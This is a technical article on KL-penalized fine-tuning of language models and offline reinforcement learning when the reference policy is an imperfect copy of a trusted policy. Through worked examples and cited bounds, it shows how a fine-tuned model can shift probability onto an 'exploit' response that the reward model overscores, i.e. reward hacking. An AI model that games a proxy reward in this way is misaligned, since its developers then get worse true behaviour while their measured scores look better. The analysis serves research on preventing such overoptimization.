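# Fine-tuning against a reference policy that is itself an imperfect copy

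## How fine-tuning is held close to a reference policy

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works. In one common form, developers train the model to earn a higher reward while penalizing it for departing from a fixed model, called the reference policy or anchor. They measure the departure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and subtract it from the reward. Chatbot developers use this method to fit language models to human preferences. Researchers in robotics and control use closely related methods to improve on recorded behavior without running a half-trained system on real equipment.

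The designers usually have in mind a trusted source of behavior, such as skilled human writers or a large, well-tested model. The reference policy is usually a copy of that source, trained to imitate it from a finite set of examples, and it contains mistakes. Since the penalty measures distance from the copy, a new model can score well by reproducing those mistakes. How much harm this does depends on which differences from the copy raise the penalty a lot and which barely raise it.

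### Policies, rewards and trajectories

A policy assigns a probability to each action available in a given situation, or state, and π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. A reward is a number that scores what happens. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that a policy produces from start to finish, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the average total reward of its trajectories. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of a trajectory as the product of the probability of the starting state and, for each step, the probability that the policy gives to the action and the probability that the environment responds with the next state. Training changes only the action probabilities in this product.

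A language model fits this scheme. The prompt x is the starting state, each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action, and the environment only appends the token to the text. One can also treat the whole response y as a single action, whose probability π(y|x) is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

The reward used in practice is nearly always a proxy for what the designers want, because a training program can't directly measure how much a person values an answer. Developers therefore train a reward model on human preferences and optimize its score instead of the true reward, as *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes.

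### What KL divergence penalizes

For two probability distributions p and q over the same outcomes,

KL(p||q) = Σ p(y)·log( p(y)/q(y) ).

The KL divergence between p and q is the average log ratio of their probabilities, log(p/q), over outcomes drawn from p. It is zero when p and q agree everywhere and positive otherwise, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. People loosely call it "KL distance", but *Regularization*, Lambert's chapter in a textbook on training from human feedback, points out that it is not a true distance. Its value can change when p and q are swapped, and it does not obey the triangle inequality.

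Suppose that a reference policy π̂ turns left at a certain junction 99 times in 100 and right once, and that a new policy π turns each way half the time. Then

KL(π||π̂) = 0.5·log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61 nats.

The right turns account for all of the divergence. If the reference turned right once in a million times, the divergence would be 6.2 nats, and if it never turned right, the divergence would be infinite. The opposite order, KL(π̂||π), averages over the reference's choices. It comes to only 0.64 nats, because the right turns, where the ratio between the two policies' probabilities is largest, have a weight of one percent.

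With the policies exchanged, the reference turns left and right equally often, and the new policy turns left 99 times in 100. KL(π||π̂) is then 0.64 nats, and it rises only to log 2, about 0.69, if the new policy never turns right. KL(π̂||π) is 1.61 nats and grows without limit as the new policy's probability of turning right approaches zero.

Reverse KL, KL(π||π̂), penalizes the policy π heavily for doing what the reference π̂ rarely does, but only lightly for dropping what the reference often does. Forward KL, KL(π̂||π), penalizes those omissions heavily. Fine-tuning with a penalty uses reverse KL, which is also more convenient because a developer can estimate it by sampling responses from the model in training and comparing the log probabilities that the two models give them.

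### The penalized objective and its solution

With the prompt left out for brevity, the fine-tuned policy π should maximize

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β·KL(π||π̂),

where E_π denotes an average over responses drawn from π, and β is the penalty weight. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, build the penalty into the reward itself, by subtracting β·log(π(y|x)/π̂(y|x)) from the score of each response. Over a trajectory this log ratio is a sum of one term per action, because the environment's own probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel.

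The best policy has an exact formula. Writing out the KL term and collecting everything under one logarithm gives

J(π) = β·E_π[ log( π̂(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / π(y) ) ].

The product π̂(y)·exp(r(y)/β) does not sum to one over all responses. Let Z be its sum, and define

π*(y) = π̂(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

This is a proper probability distribution, and the objective becomes

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π||π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π*. The optimum is therefore the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Any other policy falls short of the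 optimum by exactly β·KL(π||π*), an identity that *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) uses. To measure this gap in practice, Ziegler's team estimated the optimum for one task by reweighting many samples from the reference. They found a significant gap after two million training samples, though longer training largely closed it.

If one response earns β more reward than another, the best policy multiplies its odds against the other by e, about 2.7, relative to the reference. In the junction example, suppose the reference turns right 1 percent of the time, and the reward is 1 for a right turn and 0 for a left turn. The best policy then turns right 1.1 percent of the time at β = 10, 2.7 percent at β = 1, 60 percent at β = 0.2, and 99.6 percent at β = 0.1.

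As β goes to infinity, the optimum returns to the reference and the reward has no effect. As β goes to zero, the optimum moves onto the highest-reward responses among those the reference allows. In theory, an action with zero reference probability keeps probability zero whatever its reward. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) states the same condition for tasks with many steps, where only policies that stay within the reference's support have a finite penalized value. But a neural language model normally gives every token some positive probability, so with a small enough β, a large reward can raise the probability of almost any response. Korbak and colleagues show that with no penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the single best-scoring sequence. They argue that this would be undesirable even with a perfect reward,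 because a language model should produce varied text.

The formula also holds token by token, with the reward replaced by a value that accounts for later tokens. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, the value of a partial response is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(value/β) over next tokens drawn from the reference policy. The reference policy therefore affects both the probability of the next token and the estimate of what that token will lead to.

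### Origins

The idea comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes reward but is penalized for deviating from a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) brought it to neural sequence models in *Sequence Tutor*. They trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody and froze a copy of it. They then rewarded a second network for obeying rules of music theory and penalized it for diverging from the frozen copy. They considered the rules an incomplete account of good music and wanted the copy to supply the rest. A comparison network trained on the rules alone ended up producing notes to which the frozen copy gave an average probability of about 0.026, which is what choosing at random from the 38 possible notes and other events would give.

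In a second experiment in the same paper, the networks wrote chemical formulas for drug-like molecules. The researchers saw that a model could exploit the reward by writing long chains of carbon atoms, so they added rules against this. The fine-tuned network still tended to write simple, carbon-heavy molecules, and its score on one measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417. Jaques and colleagues attribute this partly to the reward and partly to the frozen copy. The copy already gave carbon a high probability, so a penalty for departing from it could not discourage carbon.

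Ziegler's team applied the penalty to a pretrained language model in 2019, and it became a standard part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still use it as of 2026. Recipes that train models to use tools have begun to leave it out. Lambert's *Lecture 10* lists the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as trained without it. The lecture also reports that a small penalty in the TMax recipe for command-line agents made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set β to zero. These systems often take their reward from a program that checks the answer. Such rewards are much less prone than reward models to overoptimization, in which further gains in the proxy lower the true objective.

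### Why stay close at all

The penalty lowers the reward that the fine-tuned policy earns. Researchers justify it in two main settings, in both cases because the training signal is reliable only near the data.

In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories and cannot gather more. The records might be patients' treatment histories, where testing a partly trained policy would be unsafe. Many algorithms use such data to learn a value function, which estimates the total future reward after taking a given action in a given state. They fit each estimate to the observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state and the action the current policy would take there. If the records don't contain that action, its estimated value is an extrapolation. Training favors actions with high estimated value, so it tends to select ones that the value function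 overrates. Because the agent cannot try these actions and correct the estimates, the errors persist and spread to earlier states as training continues.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, showed how severe this is on a simulated hopping robot. They trained two agents simultaneously with the same algorithm and the same stream of data, but only one agent chose the actions that generated the data. The other agent did much worse in every trial. In another test, they trained an agent on a million steps of a trained expert's behavior. The agent soon moved to actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. The expert data did not prevent this because the errors were in the value estimates for actions missing from the data.

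Pure imitation avoids the problem, but, as *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, it often cannot do better than the policy it imitates. A KL penalty is a compromise between imitation and free optimization, with β controlling the balance. It is not obviously the right compromise. Levine and colleagues give the example of data from a policy that acts uniformly at random. Every action then appears in the data, so the new policy does not need to extrapolate, but the KL term still penalizes it for concentrating on the good actions.

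*Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) gives a more formal argument for the penalty. It proves that, for finite problems, data gathered by the reference policy automatically cover the states and actions that the penalized optimum visits, up to a power law. The exponent grows with H/β, where H is the effective length of the task, so the guarantee weakens for long tasks and small penalties. The theorem assumes that the data come from the reference policy itself, which is not exactly true when the reference is a clone of the policy that gathered the data.

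The reward model is the weak point in RLHF. Ziegler's team had the reference policy write four continuations of each text, asked people to pick the best, and trained the reward model on those choices. If fine-tuning takes the policy far from the reference, the reward model has to score text unlike anything people compared, and its scores may mean little. The team could partly counter this by collecting new comparisons during training, which mattered for summarizing articles but made little difference for imitating a style.

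They also used the KL penalty for a purpose unrelated to the reward model's accuracy. In the style tasks, they asked people to judge only style and relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. This made the reference policy part of the task specification, and no term in the objective corrects its errors in modeling coherent text.

### The trusted policy and its copies

The trusted policy τ is the one that the reference is meant to stand for. The reference policy π̂ is the model that actually appears in the penalty, and the fine-tuned policy π is the one in training. Computing the penalty requires log π̂(y|x) for every response y that π produces, including responses that no person has ever written. Human demonstrators can supply examples but not these log-probabilities, which is the main reason a copy takes their place.

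The copy is usually made by behavior cloning, which records the actions τ takes in various states and chooses the model that gives those actions the highest likelihood. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that, with unlimited data, the cloning loss equals KL(τ||π̂), averaged over the states τ visits, plus a constant. Cloning therefore minimizes forward KL, while the later penalty uses reverse KL. Giving one percent probability to an action τ never takes raises the clone's loss by only about 0.01 nats, and the loss does not constrain the clone in states τ never visits.

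In offline reinforcement learning, the reference is a clone of the behavior policy, meaning whoever or whatever made the recorded decisions. The behavior policy may be mediocre, and it is "trusted" only in the sense that the data show what its actions lead to. Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020) note in *AWAC*, which presents a method for robot learning, that this policy is typically unknown, so many algorithms fit a model of it by maximum likelihood. An engineer can evaluate the policy's probabilities if a program made the decisions and someone kept the program or logged the probabilities, but nobody can if doctors or human operators made them.

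For language models, the reference is usually the supervised fine-tuned model, which is also the starting point of the optimization, according to *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025). Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict example responses token by token, so it is a form of behavior cloning. The trusted policy is that of the people who wrote the examples, and its probabilities are unavailable. Developers sometimes also alter the copy deliberately. Ziegler's team sharpened the reference's distribution, making likely tokens likelier, to improve the quality of its text.

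A distilled student is a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one, its teacher. If developers fine-tune the student for reward and use a frozen copy of it as the anchor, the trusted policy is the teacher. Anyone with the teacher's weights can compute its probability for any response, and therefore the reference error, log(π̂/τ). A developer who has only the teacher's written outputs cannot compute this error directly, just as a developer whose model learns from people cannot.

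The reference can also be a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning, a practice Lambert mentions. Its probabilities can be computed exactly. If the designers trust that checkpoint for its own sake, the reference error is zero by definition. If they value it as a stand-in for the writers whose examples trained its ancestor, it has the ancestor's cloning errors plus whatever the earlier round of optimization added.

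## How an error in the reference policy reaches the fine-tuned policy

The penalty limits KL(π||π̂), the divergence of the fine-tuned policy from the copy. Designers who want the model to stay close to the trusted policy care about KL(π||τ) instead. To relate the two, write log(π/τ) as log(π/π̂) + log(π̂/τ) and average over responses drawn from π:

KL(π||τ) = KL(π||π̂) + E_π[ log(π̂/τ) ].

The last term is the reference error, averaged over the responses that the fine-tuned policy π produces. A copy can be badly wrong about some response with little effect on this average, as long as π almost never produces that response. If training makes the response common, the same error has a large effect on the average, and the unchanged copy becomes a bad reference.

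An appendix to *Multilevel Stein variational gradient descent with applications to Bayesian inverse problems* (2021) splits the last term further. In the notation used here,

KL(π||τ) = KL(π||π̂) + KL(π̂||τ) + Σ (π − π̂)·log(π̂/τ).

KL(π̂||τ) is the copy's divergence from the trusted policy before fine-tuning. The sum at the end measures how far fine-tuning has moved probability onto responses that the copy makes too likely. For the penalized optimum, this sum is zero if exp(r/β) and the reference error are uncorrelated across the copy's responses. It is positive if the responses that the copy makes too likely tend to earn high rewards.

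### A reference error acts as a reward error

Substituting the decomposition into the penalized objective gives

E_π[r] − β·KL(π||π̂) = E_π[ r + β·log(π̂/τ) ] − β·KL(π||τ).

The two sides are equal for every policy π, so optimizing r with the copy as the anchor is the same problem as optimizing r + β·log(π̂/τ) with the trusted policy as the anchor. If the copy gives a response 100 times too much probability, the extra term adds a bonus of 4.6β, and if it gives 100 times too little, the term is a penalty of the same size. If the trusted policy never produces the response and the copy sometimes does, the bonus is infinite.

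The bonus is proportional to β, so a stronger penalty means a larger error in the reward. A stronger penalty also pulls the policy harder toward τ, and the two effects cancel. The optimum is proportional to τ·(π̂/τ)·exp(r/β), so the reference error multiplies a response's odds by π̂/τ at every β. Changing β only changes how strongly the reward then amplifies the result.

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, a 2018 tutorial, already describes moving a prior into the reward. It assumes that all actions are equally likely beforehand, and notes that this loses no generality because the reward can absorb any other prior.

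Collecting more responses during fine-tuning does not reduce the error, because more samples from π only give a more precise estimate of the distance to the wrong policy. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves the same for a related distortion, in which developers clip extreme values of the log ratio in the penalty. Clipping shifts the objective by at most β times the average absolute change in the log ratio, and the shift remains even with unlimited prompts and responses.

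Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran experiments in *Learning beyond Teacher* in which a mismatched reference enters the reward in this way. They studied on-policy distillation, where a student model writes responses and training minimizes its KL divergence from a teacher on them. Adding and subtracting the log probability of any third model turns this into a penalized reward problem in which the third model is the reference, the reward is log(teacher/reference), and β is 1. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) derives the same identity for each next token. With this reward and β = 1, the reference cancels out of the objective, so its errors do no harm.

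The reference no longer cancels when the reward has a weight other than 1. Yang's team used a weight of 1.25, which in some settings produced students better than their teachers. In one set of tests, a 1.7-billion-parameter student learned from a 4-billion-parameter teacher that had been through reinforcement learning. The reward should capture what reinforcement learning added to the teacher, so the appropriate reference is the teacher before that training, although the student's own starting model is more convenient. Switching from the student's starting model to the earlier teacher changes the reward by only a quarter of the log ratio between them, but it consistently improved results in mathematics and coding. In other tests, with a student and teacher of the same size, a weight of 1.5 sometimes made training unstable and lowered performance. Yang's team suggests that the student was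 exploiting tokens whose log ratios were too large because of bias.

### A three-action example

Suppose a model can respond to a prompt with a good answer, an ordinary answer, or an exploit that the reward model mistakenly scores very highly. The penalty weight β is 1. The trusted policy almost never uses the exploit, but the copy uses it one time in a hundred.

| Action | Proxy reward | Trusted policy τ | Copy π̂ | Optimum anchored to τ | Optimum anchored to π̂ |
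|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 53.8% | 27.3% |
| Ordinary | 0 | 0.699999 | 0.69 | 46.2% | 23.1% |
| Exploit | 5 | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.01% | 49.6% |

The copy is excellent by the measure that cloning minimizes, with a KL(τ||π̂) of 0.01 nats. Before rescaling, the optimum multiplies the exploit's reference probability by exp(5), about 148. The exploit ends up at about 0.01 percent if it starts at one in a million, but if it starts at one in a hundred, it ends up with about half of the total probability, 1.8 times the share of the good answer.

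The copy's mistake is equivalent to a reward error that adds log 10,000, or 9.2, to the exploit's reward of 5. This error hardly changes the rewards of the other two actions.

The penalty understates how far the fine-tuned policy π has diverged from τ. KL(π||π̂) is 1.66 nats, while KL(π||τ) is 6.23. The difference of 4.57 nats is the average reference error under π. The copy's own divergence, KL(π̂||τ), accounts for only 0.08 nats of this error. The other 4.49 nats arise because fine-tuning moved probability onto the exploit.

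If the exploit is worth nothing to the designers, fine-tuning also makes the model worse. The average proxy reward rises from 0.35 for the copy to 2.75, but the average true reward falls from 0.30 to 0.27. This overoptimization happens with the penalty in force and fully optimized.

The loss from choosing the wrong reference policy can also be calculated. A policy's shortfall from the penalized optimum equals β times its KL divergence from that optimum, and *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) extends this to tasks with many steps by adding up the divergences along the policy's own trajectories. With τ as the reference policy, the best policy here scores 0.42, the trusted policy scores 0.30 without fine-tuning, and the policy trained against the copy scores −3.47. The developers would see a score of 1.10 for this last policy, because they compute the penalty from the copy.

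### Two small divergences can hide an infinite one

With an ordinary distance, a fine-tuned policy close to the copy and a copy close to the trusted policy would together guarantee that the fine-tuned policy is close to the trusted one. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, give a short proof that KL divergence offers no such guarantee. Choose any small ε, up to 1. Let the trusted policy never take a certain action, let the copy take it with probability ε/2, and let the fine-tuned policy equal the copy. Then

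KL(π||π̂) = 0,

KL(τ||π̂) = −log(1 − ε/2) < ε,

KL(π||τ) = ∞.

The last divergence, KL(π||τ), is infinite because π sometimes takes actions that τ never takes. Making ε smaller brings the copy arbitrarily close to τ by the cloning measure, but the divergence remains infinite.

This example measures the copy's error as KL(τ||π̂), with the trusted policy first. Putting the copy first doesn't give a triangle inequality either. KL(π||τ) can exceed KL(π||π̂) + KL(π̂||τ), even when every probability is well above zero. *Necessary criterion for approximate recoverability* (2017), a paper on quantum information, gives a counterexample that also fits a driver at a junction, where π turns left three times in four, π̂ half the time and τ one time in four. KL(π||π̂) is 0.13 nats and KL(π̂||τ) is 0.14, but KL(π||τ) is 0.55, exactly twice their sum. In the three-action example, the same two divergences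 add up to 1.74 nats, and KL(π||τ) is 6.23.

The failure is milder for some kinds of policy. Robot controllers often draw continuous actions from a Gaussian distribution, and *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (2026) studies how large the third divergence among three Gaussians can be when the other two are fixed. If three Gaussians have equal variance and their means lie in a line, one standard deviation apart, the divergence is 0.5 nats between neighbors and 2 nats between the outer two. But this helps only if the trusted policy is Gaussian, and the policy of a human operator who has several distinct ways of doing a task is not.

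### Cloning controls the opposite direction

Behavior cloning averages its error over the trusted policy's actions, but the decomposition averages log(π̂/τ) over the fine-tuned policy's actions. In the three-action example, the exploit accounts for one in a million of the trusted policy's actions and half of the fine-tuned policy's. Cloning therefore gives almost no weight to the exploit's ratio, which matters most after fine-tuning. Cohen and colleagues point out that a small KL(τ||π̂) is typically all we can expect from imitation training.

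Developers usually can't check KL(π||τ) afterward either, because demonstrations don't reveal the trusted policy's probabilities. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, note that demonstrations are enough to evaluate the opposite order, KL(τ||π). Their algorithm maximizes reward while limiting that divergence, so it needs no copy and has no reference error. Like cloning, though, it only lightly penalizes rare behavior that the trusted policy wouldn't show.

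Without the trusted policy's probabilities, one can sometimes argue indirectly about how far the fine-tuned policy diverges from it. Cohen's team fine-tuned a language model to play a teacher in a chat, with a hard limit of 10 nats on its total KL divergence from the reference over the whole conversation. The model learned to answer students with silence much of the time. Since e^10 is about 22,000, they considered how often a teacher repeatedly says nothing in real conversations of this kind. They found even one in 22,000 implausible, and concluded that the divergence from the source of the training data probably exceeded 10 nats. The argument is reasonable, but they guessed how rare such conversations are rather than counting them.

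### Conditions that restore a guarantee

A limit on how far the copy can exceed the trusted policy is enough. Suppose that π̂(y) ≤ C·τ(y) for every response y. Then log(π̂/τ) is never more than log C, and neither is its average, so

KL(π||τ) ≤ KL(π||π̂) + log C

for every policy π and every reward. *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) proves a more general version. If the copy never gives any response more than twice the probability that the trusted policy gives it, the error costs at most 0.69 nats. The condition is one-sided. A copy that gives some response too little probability can cost the fine-tuned policy reward, but it does not weaken this bound.

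If C were 1, the copy's errors would add nothing to the limit on KL(π||τ). Two ordinary probability distributions can't meet that condition unless they are identical, because both must sum to one. Cohen and colleagues get around this by allowing the reference's probabilities to sum to less than one. The missing probability stands for asking a human for help. If such a reference never assigns more probability than the trusted policy does, any limit on KL(π||π̂) is also a limit on KL(π||τ).

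The bound with C depends on the single worst response, however rare it is. In the three-action example C is 10,000, and the bound is 1.66 + 9.21 = 10.87 nats, well above the true 6.23. Rényi divergences allow a finer trade-off. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) defines the divergence of order α between distributions p and q as

D_α(p||q) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ p^α·q^(1−α).

As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. As α goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio p/q, which is the smallest possible log C. It never decreases as α increases, so higher orders put more weight on the worst ratios.

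Rényi divergences don't obey the ordinary triangle inequality either, but *Renyi Differential Privacy* proves a weak one. For any α > 1, and any p and q greater than 1 with 1/p + 1/q = 1,

D_α(π||τ) ≤ (α − 1/p)/(α − 1) · D_{pα}(π||π̂) + D_{q(α−1/p)}(π̂||τ).

The price of chaining two divergences is a multiplier on one of them and a higher order on both. Letting α approach 1, with p and q chosen to keep the right-hand side finite, gives a version for the KL penalty. For any s > 0,

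KL(π||τ) ≤ (1 + 1/s)·KL(π||π̂) + D_{1+s}(π̂||τ).

The inequality also follows from the solution of the penalized objective. With β = 1 and any reward g, the objective is at most log Z for every policy, so E_π[g] is at most KL(π||π̂) + log E_π̂[exp(g)]. Setting g to s·log(π̂/τ), dividing by s and using the decomposition gives the inequality. *Exact simulation of diffusions and improved algorithms for log-concave sampling* (2026) proves the case s = 1 in essentially this way. *Shifted Composition III* (2024) uses that case to combine the error of an approximate sampling algorithm with the distance that would remain between an exact algorithm's distribution and the target.

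In the three-action example, s = 1 gives a bound of 7.93 nats, and s = 1/2 gives 6.35, close to the true value. With a small s, a few very bad ratios don't raise the bound much if the copy seldom produces those responses, but a small s also multiplies the divergence that the penalty allows. The best choice of s depends on how far fine-tuning moves the policy from the copy.

The order of the Rényi divergence matters a great deal for rare disasters. *Renyi Differential Privacy* calculates that if a copy's divergence of order 10 from the trusted policy is 0.1, an event with probability one in a million under the trusted policy has a probability of at most 4.4 in a million under the copy. If we know only that KL(π̂||τ), the divergence of order 1, is 0.1 nats, the event's probability under the copy could be as high as 1.2 percent.

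All these conditions limit how far the copy's probabilities can exceed the trusted policy's, and cloning enforces none of them. In Cohen's counterexample, KL(τ||π̂) can be made arbitrarily small, while C and every Rényi divergence of the copy from τ with order above 1 are infinite.

### Errors multiply over a sequence

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the per-token ratios between two models multiply as well. If the copy gives each token in a 200-token response 1.05 times the probability that the trusted policy gives it, the copy makes the whole response 1.05^200, or about 17,000, times too likely. This has the same effect as adding 9.8β to the response's reward, although the error on each token would be hard to notice.

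Such errors barely affect the average divergence. *Making the Most of Your Samples* (2014) shows that if two distributions are within a factor of 1 + ε of each other everywhere, their KL divergences in the two directions add up to at most ε·log(1 + ε). With ε = 0.05, this bound is 0.0024 nats per token. Over 200 tokens, the divergence between the copy and the trusted policy is at most 0.49 nats in either direction, even if the copy makes some responses 17,000 times too likely.

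Most responses have a much smaller error than that, because errors on different tokens partly cancel. If each token's ratio were 1.05 or 1/1.05 at random, the total log ratio would typically grow with the square root of the length, and a 200-token response would be off by a factor of about 2. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) relies on the same square-root growth in a related setting, where it limits the accumulated ratio between two policies during training and widens the limits with the square root of the token's position.

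Errors with a common cause add up instead of canceling. A copy that assigns slightly too much probability to repetition, for example, may do so at every token of a repetitive response. If the reward model also gives repetition higher scores, fine-tuning will favor the responses in which these errors accumulate. A small divergence per token is therefore weak reassurance when responses are long. At 0.05 nats per token, the total KL divergence over 200 tokens is 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to track this total rather than the per-token figure.

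### Total variation distance does worse

The trouble comes partly from KL divergence not obeying the triangle inequality, so a natural remedy is to replace it with a true distance. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. It is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. In the three-action example, the copy is 0.01 from the trusted policy, so any policy within 0.1 of the copy is within 0.11 of the trusted policy. Total variation belongs to the family of divergences that *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) analyzes as possible penalties for language models.

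Cohen and colleagues prove that limiting a policy's total variation distance from the reference is a poor safeguard even when the reference is perfect. When a policy maximizes expected reward under such a limit, any action whose probability rises above its reference value must be optimal for the reward. If a suboptimal action had gained probability, moving a little of that gain to an optimal action would raise the expected reward without increasing the distance, so the original policy could not have been the best one. When the reward is wrong, the optimal action may be the exploit, which is then the only action that gains probability.

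The three-action example shows how a KL penalty and a total variation limit differ when the trusted policy is the anchor. The KL-penalized optimum lies at a total variation distance of 0.24 from τ, and nearly all of the probability that moved went to the good answer. With a total variation limit of 0.24 instead, the best policy moves 24 percentage points from the ordinary answer to the exploit. The total variation distance would be the same if those points went to the good answer, but KL(π||τ) is about 2.8 nats for the policy that exploits and 0.12 for the one that doesn't. If the trusted policy never used the exploit, any finite KL limit would keep the exploit's probability at zero, while the total variation limit would still allow 24 percent.

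## Fitting the reference policy and measuring its error

To build a reference policy from recorded behavior, a developer chooses a class of models, fits the model in it that best predicts the recorded actions, and tests that model before fine-tuning. Theorems bound the fitted copy's error, but mostly for behavior that the trusted policy often shows. The tests therefore have to look for errors in behavior that the trusted policy rarely or never shows.

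### Choosing a model class and a loss

The model class is the set of policies that the fitting procedure can return, such as every policy that a given neural network can represent. Theorists usually assume realizability, which means that the class contains the trusted policy. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) makes this assumption for its main results. Realizability can easily fail. If human drivers pass an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, a model that outputs a single Gaussian over steering angles fits their behavior best by centering on the obstacle, and more data won't correct this. A larger class avoids this problem but needs more data to identify the right policy.

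Within the class, behavior cloning picks the policy with the lowest log loss, which is the sum of −log π̂(a|s) over all recorded state-action pairs.

In a small problem with no restriction on the class, the best fit is the recorded frequency of each action in each state. Suppose the data contain 100 visits to a state with four actions, and the trusted policy took those actions 60, 37, 3 and 0 times. The clone gives them probabilities 0.60, 0.37, 0.03 and 0. If the trusted policy really takes the fourth action once in 500 visits, about four in five datasets of this size will not include it, and KL(τ||π̂) will be infinite for clones fitted to those datasets.

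*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023), a theoretical study of fine-tuning with a penalty toward a clone, avoids the zeros by adding one imaginary visit to each action's count. The clone's probability becomes (N(s,a) + 1)/(N(s) + A), where N(s,a) and N(s) count recorded visits and A is the number of actions. The fourth action then gets 1/104, or about 1 percent. This keeps the divergence finite, but if the trusted policy never takes that action, the clone gives it too much probability. In the three-action example, 1 percent was enough for fine-tuning to raise the exploit to half of all responses.

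### How much error a finite dataset leaves

For a problem with S states, A actions and H steps, *Demonstration-Regularized RL* proves that a clone fitted to N trajectories in this way satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

KL(τ||π̂) ≤ 6·S·A·H·log(2e⁴N)·log(12HN²/δ)/N + 18·A·H/N.

The divergence covers a whole trajectory and, like the cloning loss, includes only states the trusted policy visits. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error is of order SAH/N, and the paper gives a lower bound showing this rate is the best possible.

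A more general theorem in the same paper replaces SA with a measure of the model class's dimension. It assumes that every policy in the class gives every action at least some fixed positive probability, which limits the log loss from any single action. It also assumes that the class contains a version of the trusted policy with a little uniform randomness mixed in.

The bound is more useful for showing how quickly the error falls with more data than for estimating its size. With 50 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and 95 percent confidence, the bound is 16 nats after a million trajectories and falls below 1 nat only after about 22 million.

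Foster and colleagues measure the error differently, with the squared Hellinger distance between the two policies' distributions over trajectories:

H²(π̂, τ) = Σ ( √π̂(y) − √τ(y) )².

If the class contains |Π| policies, including the trusted one, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

H²(π̂, τ) ≤ 2·log(|Π|/δ)/N.

This result doesn't assume a minimum probability, because a trajectory's contribution to the Hellinger distance can't exceed the larger of its two probabilities, while a log ratio has no limit. The result also doesn't depend directly on the length of the task, although |Π| will grow with length if the model has separate parameters for each step.

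The Hellinger distance is symmetric, so the bound also covers actions that the copy makes too likely. But it limits only the absolute difference in probability, not the ratio. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 trajectories and 99 percent confidence, the bound is 0.0037. The copy could meet it and still put 0.37 percent of its probability on something the trusted policy never does. If the exploit in the three-action example starts at 0.37 percent, the optimal policy under the penalty uses it 27 percent of the time.

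Foster and colleagues mainly study how well the clone performs when it acts on its own. They show that if the trusted policy is deterministic, the clone's expected total reward falls short by at most 4R·H²(π̂, τ), where R is the largest possible total reward. If the trusted policy is stochastic, as human writers are, the shortfall can shrink as slowly as 1/√N instead of 1/N. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

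### What the cloning bound guarantees after fine-tuning

A small KL(τ||π̂) does protect the fine-tuned policy in one respect. The penalized optimum π scores at least as well on the penalized objective as the trusted policy does, and the trusted policy's score is E_τ[r] − β·KL(τ||π̂). Since the penalty on π is never negative,

E_π[r] ≥ E_τ[r] − β·KL(τ||π̂).

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* proves this bound, with extra terms for imperfect optimization and for how far the expert falls short of the best policy. The bound rules out a copy so narrow that fine-tuning can't recover the reward the trusted policy already earned.

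But r is the proxy reward that training optimizes. In the three-action example, the theorem guarantees that fine-tuning loses at most 0.01 of proxy reward relative to the trusted policy, but this bound does not protect against the exploit.

### Staying with the recorded policy where data are thin

Some offline reinforcement learning algorithms use the reference policy more selectively than a KL penalty does. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) introduced one, SPIBB, in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*. Its reference policy is the one that generated the data, which they call the baseline. SPIBB counts how often each state–action pair occurs in the data. If a pair occurs fewer than m times, the new policy must give that action exactly the baseline's probability. The algorithm can move the remaining probability to whichever of the state's other actions has the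 highest estimated value.

In the state with 100 recorded visits, if m is 7, the new policy has to keep the baseline's probabilities for the third and fourth actions, which occurred 3 and 0 times. It can give the rest, about 97 percent, to the better of the first two.

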